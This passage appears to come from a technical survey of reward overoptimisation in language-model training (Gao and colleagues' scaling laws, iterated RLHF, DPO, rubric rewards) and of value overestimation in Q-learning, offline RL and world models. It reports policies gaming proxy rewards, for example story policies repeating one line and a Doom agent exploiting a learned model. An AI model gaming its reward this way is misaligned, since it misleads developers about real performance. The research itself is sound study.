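Four years later, Gao and colleagues measured the decline systematically in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

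One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on individual questions change erratically with n, and the gold score for this one recovered at larger n, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

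Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root makes sense if optimisation reweights the answers by e^(ts), where s is the reward model's score, as the optimal policy under a KL penalty does. For small t, the average true reward then changes by about t × Cov(true reward, s) and the KL divergence is about t² × Var(s)/2, so the gain is proportional to d.

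The full curves bend away from this straight line. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are positive constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values back into the laws gives the height.

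| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to the starting level at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly n = 1,400. The gain disappears at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 give a peak of 1.48 at 55 nats, and the gain disappears at about 400 nats. The reinforcement learning law is very sensitive to β. Reducing β by a tenth, to 0.18, raises the peak by a quarter and nearly doubles the KL divergence where it occurs.

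Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning law more for convenience. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory law for the proxy score, but it kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so it hides the loss in true performance beyond the peak. The proxy's slope is steeper than α, which they attribute to independent noise in the reward model. They attribute most of the β term to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution.

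### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size and only β fell as size increased, so policies trained against larger reward models made the same initial progress but began to degrade later.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for a single pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

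Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's faults sooner. However, they tested only two sizes, and a later experiment points the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. With one type of judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 of training and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a larger policy may move further from its starting point with each step.

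KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning reached a given gold score at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n did, and its gold score also began to decline at a much higher KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

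In these experiments, the KL penalty, which some developers rely on to prevent overoptimisation, did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the overestimation gap. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

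A penalty that stops the policy before the peak also limits performance. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of a similar constraint by a factor of 50. The weakest setting had the highest peak gold rating, 1122, compared with 357 for the strongest. These runs were fairly short, so the tightly constrained policies had probably not reached the point where further movement does harm.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

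If the reward model fails because the policy has left its training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they worked out what their law implies. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, and suppose α and β stay the same throughout. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

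R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one increases the reward by βd log k. In the made-up example, four rounds would add about 2 points to a peak of 1.48. The formula can't hold for every k, because the predicted reward would grow without limit for a fixed total distance. Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down below some minimum distance per round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) actually carried out repeated rounds of RLHF, on a smaller scale. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million and 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

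Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and the gold scores rose. For most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and every variant tested still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives.

How the policy started each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was robust, although it limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The formula assumes that every round builds on the last, so it doesn't account for bad behaviour that a policy can carry into a new round and keep even with a better reward model. On this evidence, repeated labelling is worth doing but doesn't fully solve the problem. The Atari result was clearer, perhaps because labels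 there arrived throughout training and came from the exact game score.

### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

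√min(log M, K).

The argument models optimisation as choosing one answer from a large pool whose true rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. The smaller of two limits caps the gain. First, a policy that stays within K nats of a starting policy that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows about the rewards. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M answers, whose reward is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. The full theorem replaces M with pM, where p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt.

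The KL budget should therefore grow in step with log(pM). Developers can use this to adjust the budget when the number of comparisons changes, but not to set it in the first place, because p is hard to measure. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers. The gain grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

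To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, barely more than the 99.0% explained by a curve in log M. Curves in √M and M fit far worse. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for that proxy. The square root was more clearly the better fit for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. These results are strong evidence for logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for its exact form.

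The law describes only the best achievable gain, and Aouad and colleagues fit only the highest point of each curve. They plot complete curves for four dataset sizes but don't state whether the gold reward fell after its peak or levelled off. Their theory describes levelling off. To show that the limit can be reached, they use an ideal proxy, which gives each answer the average true reward that the comparisons imply. The expected proxy score of any policy then equals its expected true reward, so the overestimation gap is zero on average and a larger KL budget can never hurt. Any fall must therefore come from differences between the ideal proxy and the network a developer trains. The experiments also reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy rather than training one.

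### Accuracy as a predictor

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which it picks the preferred answer. The two-region example in the previous section showed that a rare, serious fault can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues were more hopeful, based on weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimisation.

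In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy models. For each pair, they measured what fraction of the improvement available from optimising the gold model a policy achieved by optimising the proxy instead.

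Proxy accuracy helped predict this fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Optimisation caused almost no drop in gold score with one gold model, while with another, nearly every proxy led to a noticeable decline, including proxies about as accurate as those used with the first.

If errors were independent Gaussian noise, accuracy would be enough. Let k be the share of an apparent gain that is real, as in the previous section. Two normal variables with correlation √k agree on the order of a random pair with probability 1 − arccos(√k)/π, so

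k = cos²(π(1 − accuracy)).

At 75% accuracy, half of every apparent gain would be real, and at 90%, about nine tenths would be. Wen and colleagues calculated the same relationship numerically and found outliers it can't explain. They suggest that other kinds of error are responsible, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues concluded from the shape of their curves.

The choice of test comparisons made some difference. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred answer ranked near the top by gold score and the rejected one in the middle. This makes sense because a strongly optimised policy produces mostly high-ranking answers, so errors among those are the ones that affect it. Drawing the test answers from the policy about to be optimised did not reliably help. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of the usual two raised the correlation a little.

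In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, more accurate reward models often produced worse policies. The reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. A reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version from the same training run with 82.3% accuracy.

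One policy, trained with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, peaked at a gold rating of 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would win only about 15% of comparisons against its version at the peak. A policy trained with the same judge before the judge was fine-tuned ended higher, at 542, so a developer who picked the more accurate, fine-tuned judge and trained to the end would have got the worse policy.

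The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge, which may have biased its scores toward the verdict-only side. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge for 80 comparisons, it chose the verdict-only side's output 42 times, which is close to chance.

### Other training methods

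Some methods train a policy on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the policy as its own reward model, with an implied reward for each answer of

β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

and adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the recorded preferences. Here β sets how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point.

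The decline also occurs without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell. With loose constraints, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

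The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) began to decline almost at once, while the largest (6.9 billion) showed little or no decline under IPO.

The cause must be somewhat different here, since the policy isn't optimized against a separate network's scores. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. DPO's penalty is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, whether the policy gives them half each or gives them 1% each and C the other 98%. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability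 onto sequences absent from the training data.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was clearly related to the quality of the summaries, so these training statistics were of little use for detecting a decline in quality.

The decline also appears with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training a model on medical questions, where the rubric score and an outside gold score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, mostly because the rubric score rose, as the gold score fell by only a few points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak.

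### Gold models and human judges

Most of these experiments share a weakness, which is that the gold standard is another neural network. If optimised answers are strange enough to mislead the proxy, they may mislead the gold model too. (The Atari experiments are exempt, because a game score is exactly what it claims to be.)

The error could go in either direction. If the gold model shares the proxy's faults, it will reward the same exploits and the measured loss will be too small. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. In a small example from their riddle, best-of-n at n = 30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge".

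Raychev and colleagues found a more worrying case in story generation. They inspected the outputs of one highly rated policy at its peak, and 94% of the stories began with the same line. A gold model that compares two stories at a time can't penalise this repetition, but a human who read a few dozen of the stories surely would.

The gold model could also give low scores to unfamiliar answers that people would like, which would make the measured loss too large. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of gold model matters a good deal. Their gold models differed only in how many training labels had been flipped, and this determined whether a decline appeared.

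The best reply to the objection is that the decline also appears in human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers optimised policies against a reward model to different degrees, and human labellers compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. This is evidence from one task and an early reward model, but it shows the same rise and fall without relying on a gold model.

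There is also human evidence about the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked with existing sets of texts that several people had rated. They show that for small amounts of optimisation the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

A√KL + B·KL.

With d = √KL, this is Ad + Bd², the same form as the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, with B in place of −β. With A and B estimated from 30% of the items, the formula predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than the linear term alone. A negative B means the gains are starting to flatten.

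The agreement is encouraging, but Choi and colleagues checked their formula only up to 0.1 nats, while declines in the gold-model experiments typically begin after several nats. They say explicitly that a negative B does not predict an eventual decline.

People's labels don't always match what they want, so real human feedback adds a source of loss that gold-model experiments leave out. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong than with labels from the game score. The annotators had tried to encourage promising exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in certain directions, but the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour. Gao and colleagues call the omission of such labelling errors the main limitation of their work.

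The rise and fall therefore seems real, as it appears with exact game scores, several gold models and human readers. The fitted constants are much less trustworthy. A developer who used α and β from a gold-model experiment to calculate a safe KL divergence for a system trained on human labels would be relying on a number that nobody has checked against human judgments.

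## Overestimated values when the reward itself is correct

Performance loss can be hidden even when the reward is correct. If the reward is a video game's own score, Ĵ equals J, and the entire overestimation gap V̂ − J is the critic's error. In PPO, the critic only supplies a baseline, so its errors affect the policy indirectly. Many other agents choose the actions their critic rates highest, so they will take a bad action if the critic overestimates it enough.

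### How Q-learning trains its critic

Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind. Its critic, Q̂(s, a), forecasts the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent needs no separate policy network because it takes the action with the highest forecast, apart from occasional random actions to explore.

The critic learns from recorded moves, each consisting of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For each move, the algorithm

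1. computes the critic's forecast for every action available in s′,
2. takes the highest of these forecasts,
3. multiplies it by the discount factor γ and adds r, which gives the target, and
4. moves Q̂(s, a) a small step towards the target.

In symbols, the target is

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions a′.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the forecasts for the three actions in s′ are 4, 5 and 7. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. If Q̂(s, a) was 6 and the step size is 0.1, the update raises it to 6.13. Only 1 of the target's 7.3 came from the environment, and the other 6.3 came from the critic. Using the critic's own estimates for later states in its training targets is called bootstrapping.

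Taking the maximum causes overestimation because the same forecasts are used to choose the best action and to score it. Suppose the action with a forecast of 7 is really worth 5. The error of +2 caused that action to be chosen, and the error then entered the target. If the error had been −2, a different action would have been chosen and the error would not have entered the target. Upward errors therefore reach the targets much more often than downward ones. This is the optimizer's curse, occurring at every training step, and in Q-learning it is called maximisation bias.

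### The size of the bias

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed the bias in 1993. They assumed that the critic's errors are random and spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m actions to choose from, each target is then too high by an average of up to

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

On average, m random points divide the interval from −ε to ε into m + 1 equal gaps, each 2ε/(m + 1) wide. The highest point lies one gap below the top, at ε − 2ε/(m + 1), which equals ε times the fraction (m − 1)/(m + 1). For ten actions the fraction is 9/11, so with ε = 1 and γ = 0.99 each target is about 0.81 too high, compared with 0.33 for two actions. The bias reaches this limit when all the actions are equally good. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2ε, the errors cannot change which action is chosen, and the bias disappears.

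The errors don't have to be random or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered a state in which every action has the same true value and the critic's errors sum to zero across the actions. If the mean squared error is C, the highest forecast exceeds the true value by at least

√(C/(m − 1)).

With ten actions and C = 1, the lower bound on the overestimate is one third. The overestimate is this small when nine forecasts are each one third too high and the tenth is 3 too low. That pattern is unusual, and ordinary errors produce overestimates well above the bound. For example, errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a mean square of about one third, which gives a lower bound of 0.19, but their average overestimate is 0.82. As actions are added, the lower bound shrinks while the typical overestimate grows.

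The bias can also arise without noisy data. In a small demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate polynomial to each of ten actions, using the exact values at a limited set of states. The ten actions had identical true values, but their curves differed because each fit used different states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the known points but made the overestimation worse, because it swung more widely between them. This is discouraging for the use of neural networks, which are very flexible.

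### How bootstrapping spreads the error

An overestimate in one state becomes part of the target for the state before it. Suppose the maximum adds a fresh bias b at every state. The overestimate k steps before the end of an episode, E_k, is then

E_k = b + γE_{k−1},

which approaches b/(1 − γ) over a long episode. With b = 0.82 and γ = 0.99, the overestimate is about 7.8 after ten steps and approaches 82. Real errors are rarely so regular, but the calculation shows how small errors can add up to absurd forecasts.

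Overestimated values can change an agent's choices because the overestimates usually differ between states. If they were all the same size, the agent would still choose correctly. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. Door A leads to a single action worth 10, which the critic values correctly. Door B leads to ten actions worth 9.5 each, which the critic values with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the critic values door B at the highest of its ten estimates, which is 9.5 + 0.82, or about 10.3, on average. Switching from A to B raises the agent's predicted return from 10 to 10.3 but lowers its true return from 10 to 9.5, a hidden loss of 0.5 even though the reward is correct.

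### Overestimation in Atari games

It was unclear whether this happened in practice until van Hasselt and colleagues tested the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning that had learned to play Atari games from the screen image. DQN computes its targets with a target network, a copy of the critic updated only every 10,000 steps to keep the targets steady. That same copy still both chooses the best action and estimates its value.

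Van Hasselt et al. (2016) trained DQN on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames each. At regular intervals they averaged its value estimates over 125,000 steps of play, and they compared these averages with the discounted rewards that the trained agent actually collected. DQN overestimated the values in all 49 games. The conditions should have favoured accurate estimates, since the games were deterministic and the network was flexible enough to fit their values closely.

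In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the value estimates grew so large that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the game scores dropped as the overestimation began. A developer who watched only the critic's estimates would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

This timing alone doesn't prove that overestimation caused the drop, because training a neural network on its own forecasts can be unstable for other reasons. Training also clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent wasn't maximising exactly the game score. But changing only how DQN computes its targets, to reduce overestimation, made learning in both games much more stable. The clipping was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

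### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

The change they made is an adaptation of double Q-learning, which van Hasselt had proposed in 2010 for problems small enough to store every value in a table. Double Q-learning trains two critics on different experience. One critic picks the best action in the next state, and the other supplies its value:

y = r + γ Q̂₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action that Q̂₁ ranks highest.

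If the two critics' errors are independent, an error that gave an action the highest value in Q̂₁ does not predict the error in Q̂₂. In the example with ten equally good actions, the average overestimate falls from 0.82 to zero. When the actions differ in value, the method tends to underestimate the best action's value, because Q̂₁ sometimes picks an inferior action, whose lower value Q̂₂ estimates without bias.

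Double DQN does not add a second critic. The current network chooses the action, and the target network, which DQN already has, estimates its value. Across the 49 games, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The score in Asterix rose from 70% to 180%. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, where the raw score fell by half.

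A target network is an old copy of the critic, so it shares many of the critic's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) ran Double DQN five times on each of 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the Double DQN of van Hasselt and colleagues had scored zero.

Deep Double Q-learning trains two critics, each of which estimates the value of actions the other selects. The critics share most of a network but have separate output layers, and they learn from separately drawn samples of past experience. The algorithm reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games but didn't eliminate it. It beat Double DQN in 47 games, with an aggregate score 31% higher.

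Greater separation between the critics reduced overestimation further but didn't improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the forecasts were often too low, and the aggregate advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. When each network also had its own store of experience, overestimation fell again and performance became poor. Sharing a network seems to help the critics learn, even though it makes their errors more alike.

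### When overestimation is harmless or useful

The size of the overestimation gap is therefore a poor measure of how much performance is lost. DQN learned to play Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its own returns. As in the earlier example of a reward model with a constant offset, the loss depends on whether the errors change the ranking of the actions.

Overestimation can even help an agent explore. If the critic predicts a value of 5 for an untried action that is worth 1, the agent tries the action, receives about 1, and the next updates lower the prediction. If the action is worth 8, the agent has discovered a valuable action. Many algorithms deliberately encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the value of uncertain actions, a strategy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

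Van Hasselt and colleagues object that maximisation bias differs from a deliberate bonus, which goes to actions the agent knows little about and shrinks as the agent learns more. Maximisation bias arises from the updates, so it can inflate the value of actions the agent has already tried many times and lead the agent to repeat them for no benefit. Their results in Asterix and Wizard of Wor support this objection. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that overestimation can help or hurt, depending on the situation, which is probably the fairest summary of the Atari evidence.

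The argument from exploration also depends on the agent being able to act. If it can't try the action with the forecast of 5, nothing will correct the forecast.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, trains an agent entirely on recorded experience. It suits tasks such as driving, where records are plentiful but letting a half-trained agent practise would be dangerous. The easy way to check a critic is to run the policy, which offline training rules out. So until someone deploys the policy, an error in the critic is almost as hard to see as an error in a reward model.

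Offline training makes large errors likely too. To compute a target, the algorithm needs a forecast for the action the new policy would take in the next state. If the dataset contains no similar action in a similar state, the forecast is a guess, and the dataset has no recorded reward that could correct it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The guesses aren't necessarily too high on average, but a policy that maximises them will favour actions whose forecasts are too high.

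Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Their algorithm was DDPG, which adapts Q-learning to continuous actions such as joint forces by training a policy network to output the action that the critic rates highest. In each of three experiments, a new DDPG agent learned from another DDPG agent's data without ever acting:

- For the "final buffer" experiment, the other agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions, and the new agent learned from the complete record.
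- In the "concurrent" experiment, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing record, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it.
- In the "imitation" experiment, the record was a million steps of an already trained expert.

In all three experiments, the new agent performed much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent experiment is the cleanest comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet a large performance gap still appeared in every trial. The data-collecting agent's value estimates remained stable, presumably because whenever its value estimate for an action was too high, it soon tried that action and recorded the result.

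The agent failed to learn from the expert data, although this might seem the easiest data to learn from. It quickly began to choose actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. The expert data showed almost nothing about the results of bad actions, so the critic had no evidence against its high value estimates for actions other than the expert's.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same pattern with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent's true returns were negative while its critic's forecasts were enormous and positive. Adding more expert data didn't help, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. They describe the build-up of error with the inequality

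ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)].

Here ζ_k is the critic's total error after k rounds of training, and δ_k is its error in fitting the current round's targets. The last term is the largest expected error that can carry over from the next state. Training reduces δ_k only for actions in the dataset, so δ_k can remain large for other actions, and bootstrapping passes that error back to states that the dataset covers well.

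### Restricting the policy to familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. It first trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the dataset for a given state. To act, it samples n actions from this model, adjusts each by at most a small amount Φ, and takes the one with the highest critic value. It restricts actions in the same way when computing training targets.

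Without the adjustment, BCQ is best-of-n sampling with a critic as the scorer, so no action can become more than n times as likely as it is under the generative model. The settings n and Φ control how far the policy can move from the data. BCQ imitates the dataset when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when n is very large and Φ spans the whole range of actions.

BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that supplied the data in every task, and its value estimates were stable. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, for finite, deterministic problems with complete recorded episodes, a simplified version of BCQ learns a policy that does at least as well as the one that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset. This guarantee doesn't extend to the neural-network version.

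The restriction prevents the policy from learning to take good actions that are missing from the data. Kumar, Fu and colleagues argue that BCQ is stricter than it needs to be. If the recorded agent acted almost at random, a policy that has to resemble it will too, even when the data contain enough information to do much better. Their alternative, BEAR, allows any action that the recorded agent took with more than a minimum probability and doesn't limit how often the new policy takes it.

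### Conservative Q-Learning

Another approach leaves the policy alone and lowers the critic's forecasts for unfamiliar actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual training loss. For actions that one can list, the complete loss is

α · E[ log Σ exp Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, a_data) ] + ½ · E[ (Q̂(s, a_data) − y)² ].

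The second part is the ordinary squared error between the forecast and the target y. The sum in the penalty runs over all actions in a state, a_data is the action in the dataset, and α sets the penalty's strength. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some other action has a much higher forecast than the dataset action.

In a state with two actions, where the forecast for the recorded action is 5, the size of the penalty depends on the forecast for the unseen action. If that forecast is 10, the penalty before multiplying by α is about 5.0, and it pushes the 10 down and the 5 up with nearly its full force. If it is 3, the penalty is only 0.13.

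The theory is simplest for a version in which the penalty lowers the average forecast for the policy's own actions instead of the smooth maximum. In a one-step problem with accurate data, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a forecast for the policy that is exactly

α(C − 1)

below its true return. Here C is the average density ratio that also appeared in the bounds on reward-model error, the policy's average of π(a|s) divided by the action's share of the data. A policy that copies the data has C = 1 and no penalty. Over several steps the penalties accumulate. With limited data, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that a large enough α still keeps the forecast at or below the true return with high probability. Their proofs cover tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

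They also compared forecasts with true returns on three Hopper datasets. The figures below are predicted return minus true return, so a positive number is an overestimate. The last two columns show results for another common safeguard, training several critics and using the lowest forecast.

| Source of the data | Conservative Q-Learning | BEAR | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
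| Mediocre policy | −7 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Mediocre policy and expert | −43 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Several policies | −11 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |

Taking the lowest of several critics' forecasts clearly isn't enough by itself to prevent overestimation, probably because critics trained on the same data extrapolate in similar ways. Conservative Q-Learning was the only method that never overestimated. It also earned higher true returns than BEAR on all three datasets, by a wide margin on the two that mixed data from different policies.

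The drawback is that the penalty lowers the forecasts for rare good actions much as it does for rare bad ones. Suppose action A is worth 5 and makes up 90% of the data, while action B is worth 8 and makes up 10%. For a policy that always takes B, C is 10, so with α = 1 its forecast is 8 − 9 = −1. The policy with the highest forecast takes B only 24% of the time and earns 5.7 instead of the available 8. With α = 0.1, the forecast for always taking B is 7.1, and the agent correctly chooses that policy. But a weaker penalty also gives less protection if the value of 8 is wrong, and it is hard to know which α is right without running the policy.

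A hidden loss between two policies is possible even if the forecast never exceeds the true return. For example, the true return could fall from 10 to 8 while the forecast rises from 5 to 7. But one can safely compare such a forecast with the true return of the policy that collected the data, which one can calculate from the recorded rewards. If that policy earned 6 and the new policy's forecast is 7, the new policy is better because its true return is at least 7.

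Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still describe overestimation of unseen actions as the field's main obstacle, and they criticise strict policy constraints for missing the best policies. They train two critics and subtract a measure of the critics' disagreement from their average forecast. They shift each action slightly in the direction that raises this cautious estimate. At the setting they use, the estimate equals the lower of the two forecasts. Using the lower forecast failed badly in the table above, but they apply it only close to the current policy's action and add it to algorithms that already keep the policy near the data.

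### Learned models of the environment

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so that they can practise inside it instead of in the real environment. The average return a policy earns in the model is another kind of predicted return. It can be wrong even if the reward for every state is right, because the model may predict states that would never follow in reality.

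In *SAMBO-RL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) write the return in the model as a weighted average of returns from real episodes. To get an episode's weight, they divide each next state's probability in the model by its probability in reality, then multiply these ratios across all steps. If the model makes a lucky outcome 10% too likely at each of 20 steps, the lucky episode counts almost seven times as much as it should. In a small grid world, they found that even a slight bias in the model changed the value estimates enough to produce the wrong policy.

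A policy trained in the model will learn to exploit such errors when they raise its predicted reward. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of a task from the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs that monsters shot from across a room. In the model, the agent learned to extinguish the fireballs, which is impossible in the real game (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). In one version of the model, described in their second paper on the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), policies got the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time but did worse than a random policy in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model's predictions more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit.

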